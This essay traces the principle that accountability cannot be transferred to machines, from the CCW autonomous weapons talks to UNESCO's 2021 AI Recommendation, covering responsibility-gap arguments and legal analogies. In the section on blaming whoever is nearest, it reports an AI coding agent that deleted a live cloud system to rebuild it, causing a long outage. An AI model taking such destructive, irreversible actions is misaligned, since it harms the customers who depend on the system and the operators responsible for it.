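# How the rule that responsibility cannot pass to machines spread from weapons talks to general AI agreements

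## Where the rule began: the talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. Under principle (b), humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The idea later appeared in AI agreements outside the weapons field, almost word for word in one case and much altered in others.

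If an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed, nobody may simply blame the machine. The decision to use the weapon still belongs to people. Under the principle, human responsibility "must be retained" because a machine cannot be held accountable, and states should consider both points across the weapon's whole life cycle, from design to use. Whether "cannot" describes a fact about machines or forbids a practice is open to dispute.

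Responsibility, accountability, liability and control have distinct meanings here, though ordinary speech often blurs them. Suppose a commander launches an armed drone that picks its own targets. She is responsible for the launch in that the act, and any blame for it, is hers. She is accountable if a superior or a court can make her answer for it and impose consequences. Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Control is her ability to direct, limit or stop the drone. She may be accountable for sending the drone even if she cannot recall it, and her state may be liable for compensation even if no individual did anything wrong. Letting the drone choose targets is delegation, which under principle (b) does not transfer her responsibility to the drone.

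### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW dates from the early 1980s and has 128 parties. States add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, which binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda in 2014. After three years of informal meetings, the parties handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the talks since 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describe the group as closer to an open conference than a small panel, since every party may attend, as may observer states, international organisations and campaigners. The states gave the group a broad mandate because they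 still held very different views of what the problem was.

The group adopts its texts by consensus, so any state can block a text over a phrase it dislikes. Drafters usually respond by choosing words that opponents can each interpret in their own way, or by deleting the passage. The peace organisation WILPF reported that Belgium warned in 2026 against a "consensus spree" in which delegations keep deleting paragraphs. A sentence that survives this process has very wide support, but it may require very little of anyone.

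### The worry about an accountability gap

Principle (b) grew out of an argument about who would be held responsible for a robot's crimes. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which the researcher Bonnie Docherty delivered to the CCW states in April 2016, summarizes that argument. If someone deliberately builds or sends a robot to commit a war crime, courts could presumably convict that person. Docherty focused on the harder case, in which a robot unexpectedly does something unlawful.

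She then considered who could be held responsible. She argued that a machine cannot be punished, and that the robot, not the operator, decided on the attack. Command responsibility, the doctrine that holds officers liable for their subordinates' crimes, applies where the officer knew or should have known of the crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander could not have known about an unforeseeable act, and cannot reasonably be faulted for failing to punish a machine. That leaves civil suits against the manufacturer or the programmer. But American defence contractors are generally immune from liability for harm their products cause, and most victims would find a suit in a foreign court impractical or too expensive. Docherty called the result an accountability gap and proposed prohibiting weapons that operate outside human control.

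This argument depends largely on the claim that the robot made the decision to attack. If the launch is treated as the decision instead, a human can be held responsible. The British officer Alan Brown took roughly this line at the expert group's meeting in November 2017. According to *Losing control*, a report on that day's session (Acheson, 2017), he argued that a gap in responsibility could open only if states changed the law. Armies already hold humans to account when soldiers misuse equipment or choose badly, he said, and responsibility would lie with the commander. This is a fair reply about misuse and bad choices, but it does not quite address Docherty's case, in which the commander uses the weapon properly and it then does something nobody foresaw.

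### From a remark in 2017 to a principle in 2019

The earliest traceable use of the wording comes from the same day. Kathleen Lawand, of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the group that the law of armed conflict addresses humans, and that its duties rest on those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. She added that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, a computer programme or a weapon system. Acheson paraphrases her, so the exact words may not be Lawand's. Others may also have said much the same before her. Lawand's point about accountability was part of a longer argument for a direct link between what a human operator intends and what the attack does. She thought some weapons might need constant supervision to keep that link.

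On the same panel, Marie-Helen Parizeau, from UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, argued that nobody can delegate to a machine the moral responsibility for taking a human life. Xavier Oberson, a law professor in Geneva, noted that an autonomous weapon would have no legal personality, so it could not hold duties or be sued in its own name. He said prosecutors would therefore have to trace a "chain of liability" from production to use. The Russian professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov thought a treaty premature without a definition. He suggested non-binding guidelines or guiding principles to record first common understandings, the format that the group eventually chose.

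In 2018 the group, led by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill (later the UN's technology envoy), agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles, including principle (b). It is unclear who proposed principle (b). The group issued the list as its collective work, and Richard Moyes's paragraph-by-paragraph *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, credits nobody. Lawand's remark makes it plausible, but not certain, that the phrase came from the ICRC.

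The next year's talks did not change the sentence. Under a new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the group dropped the word "possible" and added one principle, on the interaction between humans and machines. The states parties adopted the eleven principles that November. By then, France and Germany were already presenting the list as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping that urged states to promote the principles worldwide.

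### Why opponents could agree on it

Docherty and Brown both argued from the premise that a machine cannot be held responsible, but they reached opposite conclusions. Docherty concluded that nobody would be held responsible, so states should ban the weapons, while Brown concluded that the commander is responsible, so existing law is enough. Principle (b) includes their shared premise but neither conclusion.

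The same pattern held for governments. In the *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), Gjorgjinski recorded a strong common conviction that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, but a split over whether autonomy could create an accountability gap at all. The proposals before the group included a binding treaty with a moratorium in the meantime, a political declaration, better legal reviews of new weapons, and no further legal measures. A government could hold any of these positions and still endorse principle (b).

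"Human control" did not gain the same acceptance. Most states used the term, and many thought control was necessary for obeying the law. Australia and the United States objected that people interpreted it in different and even contradictory ways, and the United States preferred "human judgement", which matched its own military directive. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and others suggested alternatives, including human supervision, human involvement, human authority and human responsibility. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the US delegation's insistence, despite protests from Brazil and others.

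Responsibility was probably easier to agree on than control, because a duty of control limits what a military may build and how it may fight. Some delegations wanted humans to supervise weapons in real time, and others pointed out that many weapons already in service do not allow it. A statement that humans remain responsible does not rule out either kind of weapon. It also does not specify when the responsible human must act, since the principle covers the entire life cycle. The states affirmed the whole list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so none of them gave up a negotiating position by agreeing.

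Moyes thought the sentence useful but arguably something to take for granted, though he found that some people forgot it, including some on his own side of the debate. Campaigners who complain that an autonomous weapon "will not be able to apply" the rule of proportionality (the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain) are treating a human duty as the machine's. His more serious objection concerns the words "responsibility" and "accountability". In his example, an army authorises a system to hunt for a week over a wide area. The chain of command makes some officer accountable for whatever it hits, yet she may have had so little influence over the outcome that it is unreasonable to call her responsible for it. Moyes feared that armies would gradually get used to this, spreading both responsibility and accountability through the organisation until no one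 held either. Principle (b) does not protect against that, because the army in his example has transferred nothing to a machine.

### The companion principle on accountability

Principle (d) comes closer to his concern. It requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon, in line with applicable international law, including by operating such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

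Principles (b) and (d) do different things. Principle (b) concerns decisions on use and rules out holding the machine responsible for them. Principle (d) also covers development and deployment, and it requires that someone actually be held accountable. It refers to a legal standard and includes the chain of command as a means of ensuring accountability. A state that blamed a faulty drone for a massacre would violate (b). A state that accepted human responsibility in principle, but kept no record of who had authorised the launch and investigated nobody, could claim to respect (b) while failing to meet (d).

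Moyes also inferred from (d) that gaps in accountability come from how people organise an army, not from the technology itself. He thought this partly helpful, because it counters the claim that autonomy must produce a gap. But governments also make this argument when they want to handle autonomy under their existing procedures, and he criticised British and Australian papers for tending towards that approach. Neither principle specifies which human is accountable, or what that person must have known or intended.

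### The rule in 2026

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists principle (b), the clause on responsibility, among the core points on which the group has reached consensus after more than a decade. In 2023 the states gave the group the new task of formulating the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, organised the work around a draft that he revised after each round.

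Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable "at all times" for their decisions, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The drafters had added responsibility to accountability as something that cannot be transferred, and had replaced "human responsibility" with a list of who bears it. Two of the three on the list, states and parties to a conflict, are not human beings, so the sentence on its own would be satisfied if a state were held accountable and no person was. The next paragraph prevents this by requiring states to ensure individual accountability. Other paragraphs call for training, understandable controls, and internal procedures to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

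Campaigners as well as governments supported the clause. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement from the coalition that wants a treaty, welcomed its survival in March, and a United Nations transcript of the group's last session records a delegation singling it out for support. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes, some of them fundamental. The December draft is therefore not a reliable guide to the final wording, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the adopted elements still expressly rule out transferring responsibility for the weapons' use to machines.

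The states did not agree on what adopting the elements meant. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that it would join only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that every "must" in them reflects duties a state already has. According to the United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate also opposed any use of the text as a step towards a binding treaty, which many other states wanted. By September more than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

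The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. It endorsed the elements, including the non-transfer clause, but did not open negotiations on a protocol. It gave the expert group two more years, with ten days of meetings in each, to turn the elements into a full text, again by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The group's report, due in 2028, is to recommend whether the text should be binding.

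The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding document; Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others had wanted a draft protocol within one year. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. Three weeks earlier, 163 states had backed a call to move to negotiations and five had opposed it in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. A majority of that size would not be enough in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and any party to the convention can block one by objecting.

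The clause has the formal backing of a treaty body with 128 parties, but it is not legally binding in itself. The ICRC complained that the elements as a whole mostly confirmed general principles of existing law, and that the group had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions. Both criticisms reasonably apply to the clause as well.

### Five later texts

Outside the CCW, five documents address the same question for other kinds of AI or other institutions:

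- The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, covers AI in general and is not legally binding.
- The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, is a non-binding statement open to endorsement by other states.
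- The Blueprint for Action, which states endorsed in Seoul in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is also non-binding.
- The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted in May 2024, is a treaty and binds the parties that ratify it.
- The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a group of civil society and research organisations published in September 2025 with the signatures of scientists and political figures, is a public appeal to governments and has no legal force.

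## What it can mean to say that responsibility cannot be transferred

The drafters of the five later texts often changed only a few words, so comparing their work with principle (b) means first taking the sentence apart. Four elements matter:

- The bearer is the person or body that is responsible. Principle (b) has only "human", which could mean the operator, the general or the engineer. Other drafters might name states, companies or everyone who helps to build and run a system.
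- The object is what the bearer is responsible for. In principle (b) it is decisions on the use of weapons. A wider text could cover everything a system does.
- The exclusion is what the drafters rule out. Here it is the transfer of accountability to machines. They could instead have ruled out replacing human responsibility, or ceding a decision to a machine at all.
- The force is the strength of the wording: "must", "should" or merely "acknowledge".

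A ban on ceding decisions to machines makes the largest practical difference, because it is the only one of the three bans that limits what may be automated. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patients get a scan first. Under a ban on transferring responsibility, the hospital may do this but must answer for the result. Under a ban on replacing human responsibility, it may also do this, and its lawyers might argue that the software carries some of the responsibility, provided the humans keep theirs. Under a ban on ceding the decision, a doctor has to choose.

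How strongly a text is worded is separate from whether it is legally binding. Diplomats can fill a non-binding declaration with "must", and a treaty can contain a clause in which the parties only "acknowledge" something. Principle (b) combines stronger and weaker wording, since humans "must" retain responsibility but states "should" consider this across the weapon's life cycle. The key verb, "cannot", on its face does not express an obligation.

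### Four readings of "cannot"

As a statement about law, the clause means that machines are not subjects of law. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, she cannot sue the robot, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing. That is true today but could become false, because legislatures gave companies legal personality and could do the same for robots. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2019) recalls in *Responsibility and AI*, a study for the Council of Europe, that a committee of the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2016 to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Parliament's own policy department emphatically opposed this.

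The clause may also be a moral claim that machines cannot deserve blame. If a care robot drops a patient, her family may curse it, but it neither meant to hurt her nor knew that it had. Yeung reports that most scholars deny machines moral responsibility because they lack intentions, cannot act voluntarily, and are not aware of what they do or what will follow. No statute could give machines these capacities, though a very different kind of machine might have them. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that the word "autonomous" causes confusion. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company benefits from this confusion when it attributes an accident to its product's "autonomous behaviour".

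In a third possible reading, "cannot" means "may not", and the statement is a rule that bars defendants in court from blaming the machine. They might still win on other grounds. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". As Medsker and Virmani recount, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Some legislatures have begun to write a rule against this kind of defence into statute.

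Finally, the clause may express a design duty to build and use systems so that someone can answer for them. For example, an army might buy a drone that keeps no record of who set its target list. After an unlawful strike, investigators could not find out who chose the target, so no human would answer for the strike, even though nobody blamed the drone. The army would already have broken the design duty when it put the drone into service. The sentence in principle (b) about the life cycle fits this reading best, since people would not need to consider a fact about law or morals at the design stage.

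A government can accept all four readings together, but it does not have to. A government that wants no new obligations can read the clause as a statement of fact and change nothing, while a campaigner can cite the same words as a reason to reject a weapon.

### A duty that stays behind when the work moves

Lawyers have long dealt with cases in which one party hands over a task and keeps the liability. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex, and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard did not work for the education authority; an independent contractor had supplied them. Under English law, a client is not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, and two lower courts threw out the girl's claim that the authority owed her a "non-delegable duty". In *Woodland v Essex County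 Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court reinstated the claim and sent the case back to the High Court to establish the facts.

An ordinary duty of care would have required the authority only to be careful in what it did itself, while a non-delegable duty would have required it to ensure that whoever gave the lesson took care. Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, explained that the work can usually be delegated, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's". If the facts were as the girl alleged, he said, the authority could be liable even if it had no control over the pool where she was injured, because it had control over her and had delegated part of its own teaching job. The older judgments he relied on allow a client to make the contractor promise to reimburse it. The contractor then ends up bearing the cost, but the victim can still claim from the client.

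Sumption treated this as exceptional, and thought the main difficulty was "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule". For the exception to apply, the victim must be especially vulnerable or dependent, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no say in how the defendant does the job. The contractor must also have been negligent in the function that the defendant took on and handed over to it. The exception doesn't cover a taxi firm that drives pupils to school if the authority's duty is only to arrange and pay for transport.

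*Woodland* therefore applies more readily to AI in schools, hospitals and care homes than to AI in war, where the civilians near a target are in nobody's care. English judges have also recognised non-delegable duties for unusually dangerous work, which seems closer to the use of weapons, but Sumption thought many of those decisions rested on arbitrary distinctions. Software also cannot be negligent in the usual sense, so a court would have to ask whether its lesson or diagnosis met the standard of a careful human.

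The reason for keeping the duty in place also differs. The girl could sue the swimming teacher and the contractor, and the judges had to decide whether the authority could also be liable. With a machine, there is nobody else to take over the duty. Principle (b) is based on that fact, so it does not specify which human or institution a court should order to pay.

### The responsibility gap

The authority in *Woodland* could be liable without having done anything blameworthy. Philosophers who write about a "responsibility gap" mostly worry about blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn had broken the usual practice of holding the maker or operator responsible. His argument, with one step that he left mostly implicit, runs as follows:

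1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. The people who make or run a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, and often cannot step in.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So when it does harm, nobody is responsible.

Yeung sets out the technical case for the second step. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its designers cannot read directly and can only probe with tests. A system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, may keep learning while in use, so its designers have to allow some mistakes. In genetic programming, the machine writes its own code. The machine may also operate where its maker cannot observe it, among people and situations the maker never encountered. Control gradually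 passes from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. He imagined a robot that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that its programmers might not be responsible, because they may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets. He also argued that neither the commander nor the robot was responsible, for much the same reasons Human Rights Watch gave in 2016. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow thought society could do without the machines. He believed a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

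Step 4 is the non-transfer clause read as a moral claim. It is a premise of the argument for a gap, because if machines could take on responsibility, there would be no gap. Diplomats sometimes cite the clause as if it answered the worry about a gap, but a reply has to dispute one of the other steps or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems.

One reply is that AI is a tool, so any fault must lie with some human, whether programmer, manufacturer or user. This works for misuse, but as a general answer it assumes what it needs to prove, because an AI system, unlike a hammer, can change its behaviour after it is sold.

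A better reply is to lower the standard in step 1 from what people actually knew to what they could reasonably have foreseen, as the law of negligence does. Yeung discusses the Uber car that killed a woman in 2018 while in self-driving mode. She was pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags, and the software misclassified her as another vehicle. The developers probably could not have foreseen that exact mistake, but they could well have foreseen that the sensors would misclassify some oddly shaped object and that somebody might die. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly one describes it, and no description is uniquely correct. Courts can find fault under this approach, but they have a good deal of discretion.

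The second step is also weaker than it looks. Someone who knows that she cannot predict a machine knows something important about it, and releasing it anyway is a choice. Richard Moyes made a related point about weapons in Article 36's commentary on the guiding principles. He argued that people can always comply with the law, since they can decline to launch an attack, suspend it or change its parameters. This is probably the strongest reply to Matthias and Sparrow. It does not cover cases where everyone tested carefully, the risk was small and worth taking, and the machine still killed someone. But sometimes a well-maintained brake fails and nobody is to blame either, so the remaining gap may not be new.

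Yeung mainly objects that the argument rests on a "choice-based" theory of responsibility, which focuses on whether the agent deserves blame and neglects the victim. Legal systems have other models. In Europe, manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products even without proof of fault. Someone who violates a human right is legally responsible whatever they intended. So where the law requires companies to respect free expression, Facebook would be responsible for wrongly deleting a famous war photograph even if an algorithm deleted it without human involvement. Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when nobody can identify the firm at fault or that firm has gone bankrupt.

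These models rebut half of Matthias's original claim that makers and operators could be neither morally responsible nor liable. He was wrong about liability, which legislatures can assign as they please, but blame is harder to assign by statute. That difficulty matters most for war crimes, because a conviction generally requires proof of the defendant's state of mind.

Other philosophers think that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few, and that the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. An AI system is the work of the people who design the model, label the data, write the software and later update it. Yeung describes this as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute that it is very difficult to say who is to blame.

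Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split the responsibility gap into four. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias described, arises when nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to one another what they did through an opaque system. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. An active responsibility gap arises when designers and users do not recognize or act on their duty to prevent harm. The division shows how one remedy can leave most of the problem unsolved. An insurance fund, for instance, would compensate the victim of a faulty welfare decision but leave all four gaps open.

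One could also close the gap by rejecting step 4. *From coder to creator* (Matthias 2009) proposes five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, without settling whether they have minds. It also suggests "quasi-responsibility" as a way to handle the gap. Governments that accept the non-transfer clause have rejected this option, whether or not they considered it.

### Blaming whoever is nearest

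When a machine fails, organisations often find someone to blame, although according to the gap argument nobody will take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. The person closest to the machine takes the blame for a failure that he or she could only partly control, which protects the company or the technology.

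Elish's standard example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. As Yeung retells it, ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft amid alarms and confusing readings, and they made a series of mistakes. News reports focused on those mistakes, but Elish pointed out that the automation had changed what the pilots could control and created new ways for them to make mistakes.

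Investigators reached a similar conclusion after a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in May 2016. They found no specific defect in the system, which had failed to detect the truck but had worked as designed. They held that the driver had relied on it too much, since Tesla had warned customers to supervise it. They also found that the car's method of checking whether the driver was paying attention, which was to sense pressure on the steering wheel, was ineffective.

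Software engineers can end up in the same position. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a fault in one of its cloud services in December 2025. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure, but narrower permissions would have prevented it. Their stronger objection is that Amazon required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them, but had never extended the rule to agents. The company, rather than one engineer, was responsible for that omission.

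Putting a human "in the loop" to approve what a machine proposes can make matters worse. Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that such a person may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, especially under stress. They also have a reason not to interfere, because someone who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong carries the blame alone. According to Medsker and Virmani, real oversight requires a human who knows why the system proposes an action and whether it is reversible, and who has time to judge it and the technical means to stop it. Without these, an approval step mainly gives the company a legal defence.

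A non-transfer clause does not prevent any of this, because it does not specify which human is responsible. When a company blames the engineer, or an army blames the sergeant at the screen, responsibility stays with a human, as the clause requires.

The education authority in *Woodland* might also have had no control over the events, yet making it liable seems fair. It had chosen to hand the lesson over, it could pick the contractor, and it would pay money rather than go to prison. The pilots of Flight 447 had not chosen any of the arrangements that defeated them. Liability without control may be acceptable for an institution that arranges the delegation or profits from it, but it is much harder to defend for an employee who is merely present.

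### Does "must" follow from "cannot"?

Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility "since" accountability cannot be transferred to machines. On a quick reading, the reason undermines the conclusion. If a transfer is impossible, humans keep their responsibility whatever they do, so there is no need to require them to keep it.

Replacing "cannot" with "may not" does not help much. The sentence would then mean that humans must keep their responsibility because they are not allowed to give it away, and those two instructions are nearly the same.

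But responsibility can disappear without passing to anyone, as when an army keeps no records, divides a decision among forty people, or sends out a weapon that nobody understands. The clause then gives a real reason for the duty, because a machine cannot take on the responsibility that people lose, so people must take care not to lose it. The inference also needs the premise that somebody ought always to be responsible for the use of a weapon. The states left this premise unstated, perhaps because none of them would deny it.

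On this reading, principle (b) imposes a design duty as well as stating an impossibility. The reading also makes some sense of the switch from "responsibility" to "accountability" halfway through. No one can make a machine answer to a court, so humans have to stay responsible in a way that lets a court hold them to account. But the wording does not require a government to accept this reading over the emptier one.

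In Article 36's commentary, Moyes remarked that the clause is arguably something to take for granted, which amounts to objecting that it is empty. He thought the sentence on the life cycle also added little unless states explained how autonomy could strain the link between responsibility and accountability. His example of the officer in charge of the week-long hunt is a hard case even for the more generous reading. She has not given up any responsibility, and her superiors can still call her to account, but she becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for outcomes she barely influenced.

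In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) try to set out what retaining responsibility would take. They accept the principle as undisputed but complain that governments have hardly discussed how to apply it. In a summary on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2023), they call this a major gap because states already have a legal duty to prevent and suppress violations of the law of armed conflict. Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, likewise argues that the guiding principles need a mechanism for assigning accountability.

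Bo and colleagues separate two questions that the word "responsibility" covers. The first is what each person must do to behave lawfully. The second is who answers for a violation after it happens, and under which rules. The expert group had spent most of its time on the first question. The researchers argue that the second helps answer the first, since working out whom a court could convict shows what each person ought to have done.

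Their answer has three main parts. Armies need to fix in advance who does what, where and when, from the developer to the commander. States need to define what each of these people must know and foresee, and how much care they must take. And investigators must be able to trace a violation to the people responsible for it. Automation may help with tracing, because a weapon can log events automatically and an army can log who made each decision, but it may also make tracing harder if investigators cannot tell a technical glitch from a human's unlawful choice. The researchers conclude that a state should not develop or use a weapon whose features prevent an effective investigation.

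That conclusion turns principle (b) from a statement about machines into a test that an army can apply before buying a weapon, and some weapons would fail it. It also meets the objection that the principle is empty, since a state could plainly break such a duty.

A scheme of roles only partly answers Moyes's worry about the officer. Bo and colleagues found agreement that a commander who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians could face prosecution, but no agreement about one who is merely reckless, for example by learning too little about the target area or ignoring the risk that the weapon will perform badly there. States also disagreed about whether responsibility spreads across a network of people or rests with a single commander. A scheme of roles could therefore protect Moyes's officer by showing that others made the decisive choices, or it could equally assign her all the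 responsibility in writing beforehand.

The researchers expect that violations will increasingly come from many small failures in an organisation rather than from one person's crime. They therefore want armies to hold routine administrative inquiries, which can examine faulty procedures even when no one is suspected of a war crime. The law of state responsibility could also apply when no individual is guilty, because a state answers for the conduct of all its agents. But this is uncertain, because governments still dispute whether an unintended attack on civilians breaks the rule against targeting them.

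## From weapons to all AI: the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021

The diplomats who agreed on principle (b) had a mandate to discuss only weapons, not AI in hospitals, banks or welfare offices. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, addressed the same subject for all kinds of AI. A group of 24 independent experts wrote a draft in 2020, and UNESCO's member states negotiated over it in 2021. On 23 November 2021 they adopted the final text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

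The Recommendation's closest equivalent to principle (b) is a clause in paragraph 36: "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Four other paragraphs cover who is responsible, what they are responsible for, and which decisions people should keep for themselves. Suppose a city buys software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The software ranks a caller having a heart attack near the bottom, and the caller dies before an ambulance arrives.

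- Under paragraph 26, a human should make the final decision where lives may be at stake, or where the effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse. A dispatcher should therefore have had the last word on who waited.
- Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". This includes cases of remedy, so it applies when the caller's family seeks redress.
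- Under paragraph 36, the city may choose to rely on the software and cede control to it in limited contexts, but keeps the ultimate responsibility. As a rule, it should not cede life-and-death decisions at all.
- Under paragraph 42, responsibility and liability should always ultimately be attributable to "AI actors", in line with the role each of them played. Here these include the software company, the city and the dispatcher.
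- Under paragraph 68, governments that write rules for AI should take into account that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The family could not sue the software, and the city could not offer it as a defendant.

The first four belong to the Recommendation's principles. Paragraph 68 is among the policy actions, which set out how governments should put the principles into practice.

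### How the rule widened

While principle (b) covers decisions on the use of weapons, UNESCO's rule covers every stage in the life of any AI system, from research and design through trade and financing to disassembly. If the ambulance software failed because a contractor had mislabelled old calls from one district, someone should answer for the labelling as well as the dispatch.

It is less clear whether the Recommendation still covers weapons. The experts' draft of September 2020 listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues. The nearest items in the adopted list are "dual use" and "security and policing", and paragraph 1 limits the whole Recommendation to matters within UNESCO's mandate. An army could therefore argue that the text does not apply to it. But the sentences on life-and-death decisions contain no military exemption, and choosing a target is clearly such a decision.

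The Recommendation also changed who can be responsible. Principle (b) refers only to "human" responsibility, while three of UNESCO's five paragraphs plainly allow a company to be responsible. The law already lets people sue companies, and this probably helps victims, because a software supplier is more likely than a dispatcher to have money and insurance. But it fits awkwardly with paragraph 36, which says that AI cannot replace "human" responsibility. If the supplier paid the family a settlement and nobody established which of its employees had done what, the city could say that it had met paragraphs 35, 42 and 68, but it would be harder to say that a human had been held to account.

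The term "AI actor" covers almost everyone else. UNESCO defines it as anyone involved in at least one stage of the life cycle, and its examples include programmers, universities, businesses and end-users. Financing counts as a stage, so investors are included too. Jake Moffatt, the customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled, would count as an end-user. Paragraph 42 limits each actor's responsibility with the phrase "corresponding to their role". Without that phrase, it would make the victim of a faulty system one of the people responsible for it. The phrase also gives some protection to employees who work directly with the system. A dispatcher who had four seconds to approve a ranking played a smaller part than the managers who designed her job. But UNESCO offers no method for measuring roles, so a supplier and a city can each insist that the other had the larger one.

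The verb also differs, since paragraph 36 excludes replacing human responsibility rather than transferring it. The paragraph protects only "ultimate" responsibility, so a lawyer could accept that the city is ultimately responsible and still argue that the software bears part of the immediate responsibility. Paragraph 68 largely rules out this argument in law, because something without legal personality cannot owe anyone compensation, but the moral argument remains open.

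The Recommendation mostly uses "should" when it discusses responsibility. The "can never" in paragraph 36 is on its face a statement of fact rather than an obligation. The only "must" on this subject is in paragraph 68, which says responsibility "must always lie" with persons, but governments only "should" take this into account.

### Ceding control and keeping responsibility

The Recommendation accepts in paragraph 36 that people may choose to rely on an AI system because it works better or faster, and may even cede control to it in limited contexts. It holds them responsible for what follows because the decision to cede control is their own.

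This is close to Alan Brown's position in the weapons talks, and it has the same weakness when a carefully tested system fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. A court could fairly make the city pay, but it is harder to say that anyone there deserves punishment.

UNESCO's staff had seen part of this difficulty before the experts began. In April 2020 they gave the group a background paper, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, in which they warned that "responsibility" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had distinguished four, and the staff thought two mattered here: causal responsibility, which means that someone or something brought a result about, and liability, which means bearing the consequences. Neither implies the other, so the staff advised the experts to make clear which one they meant.

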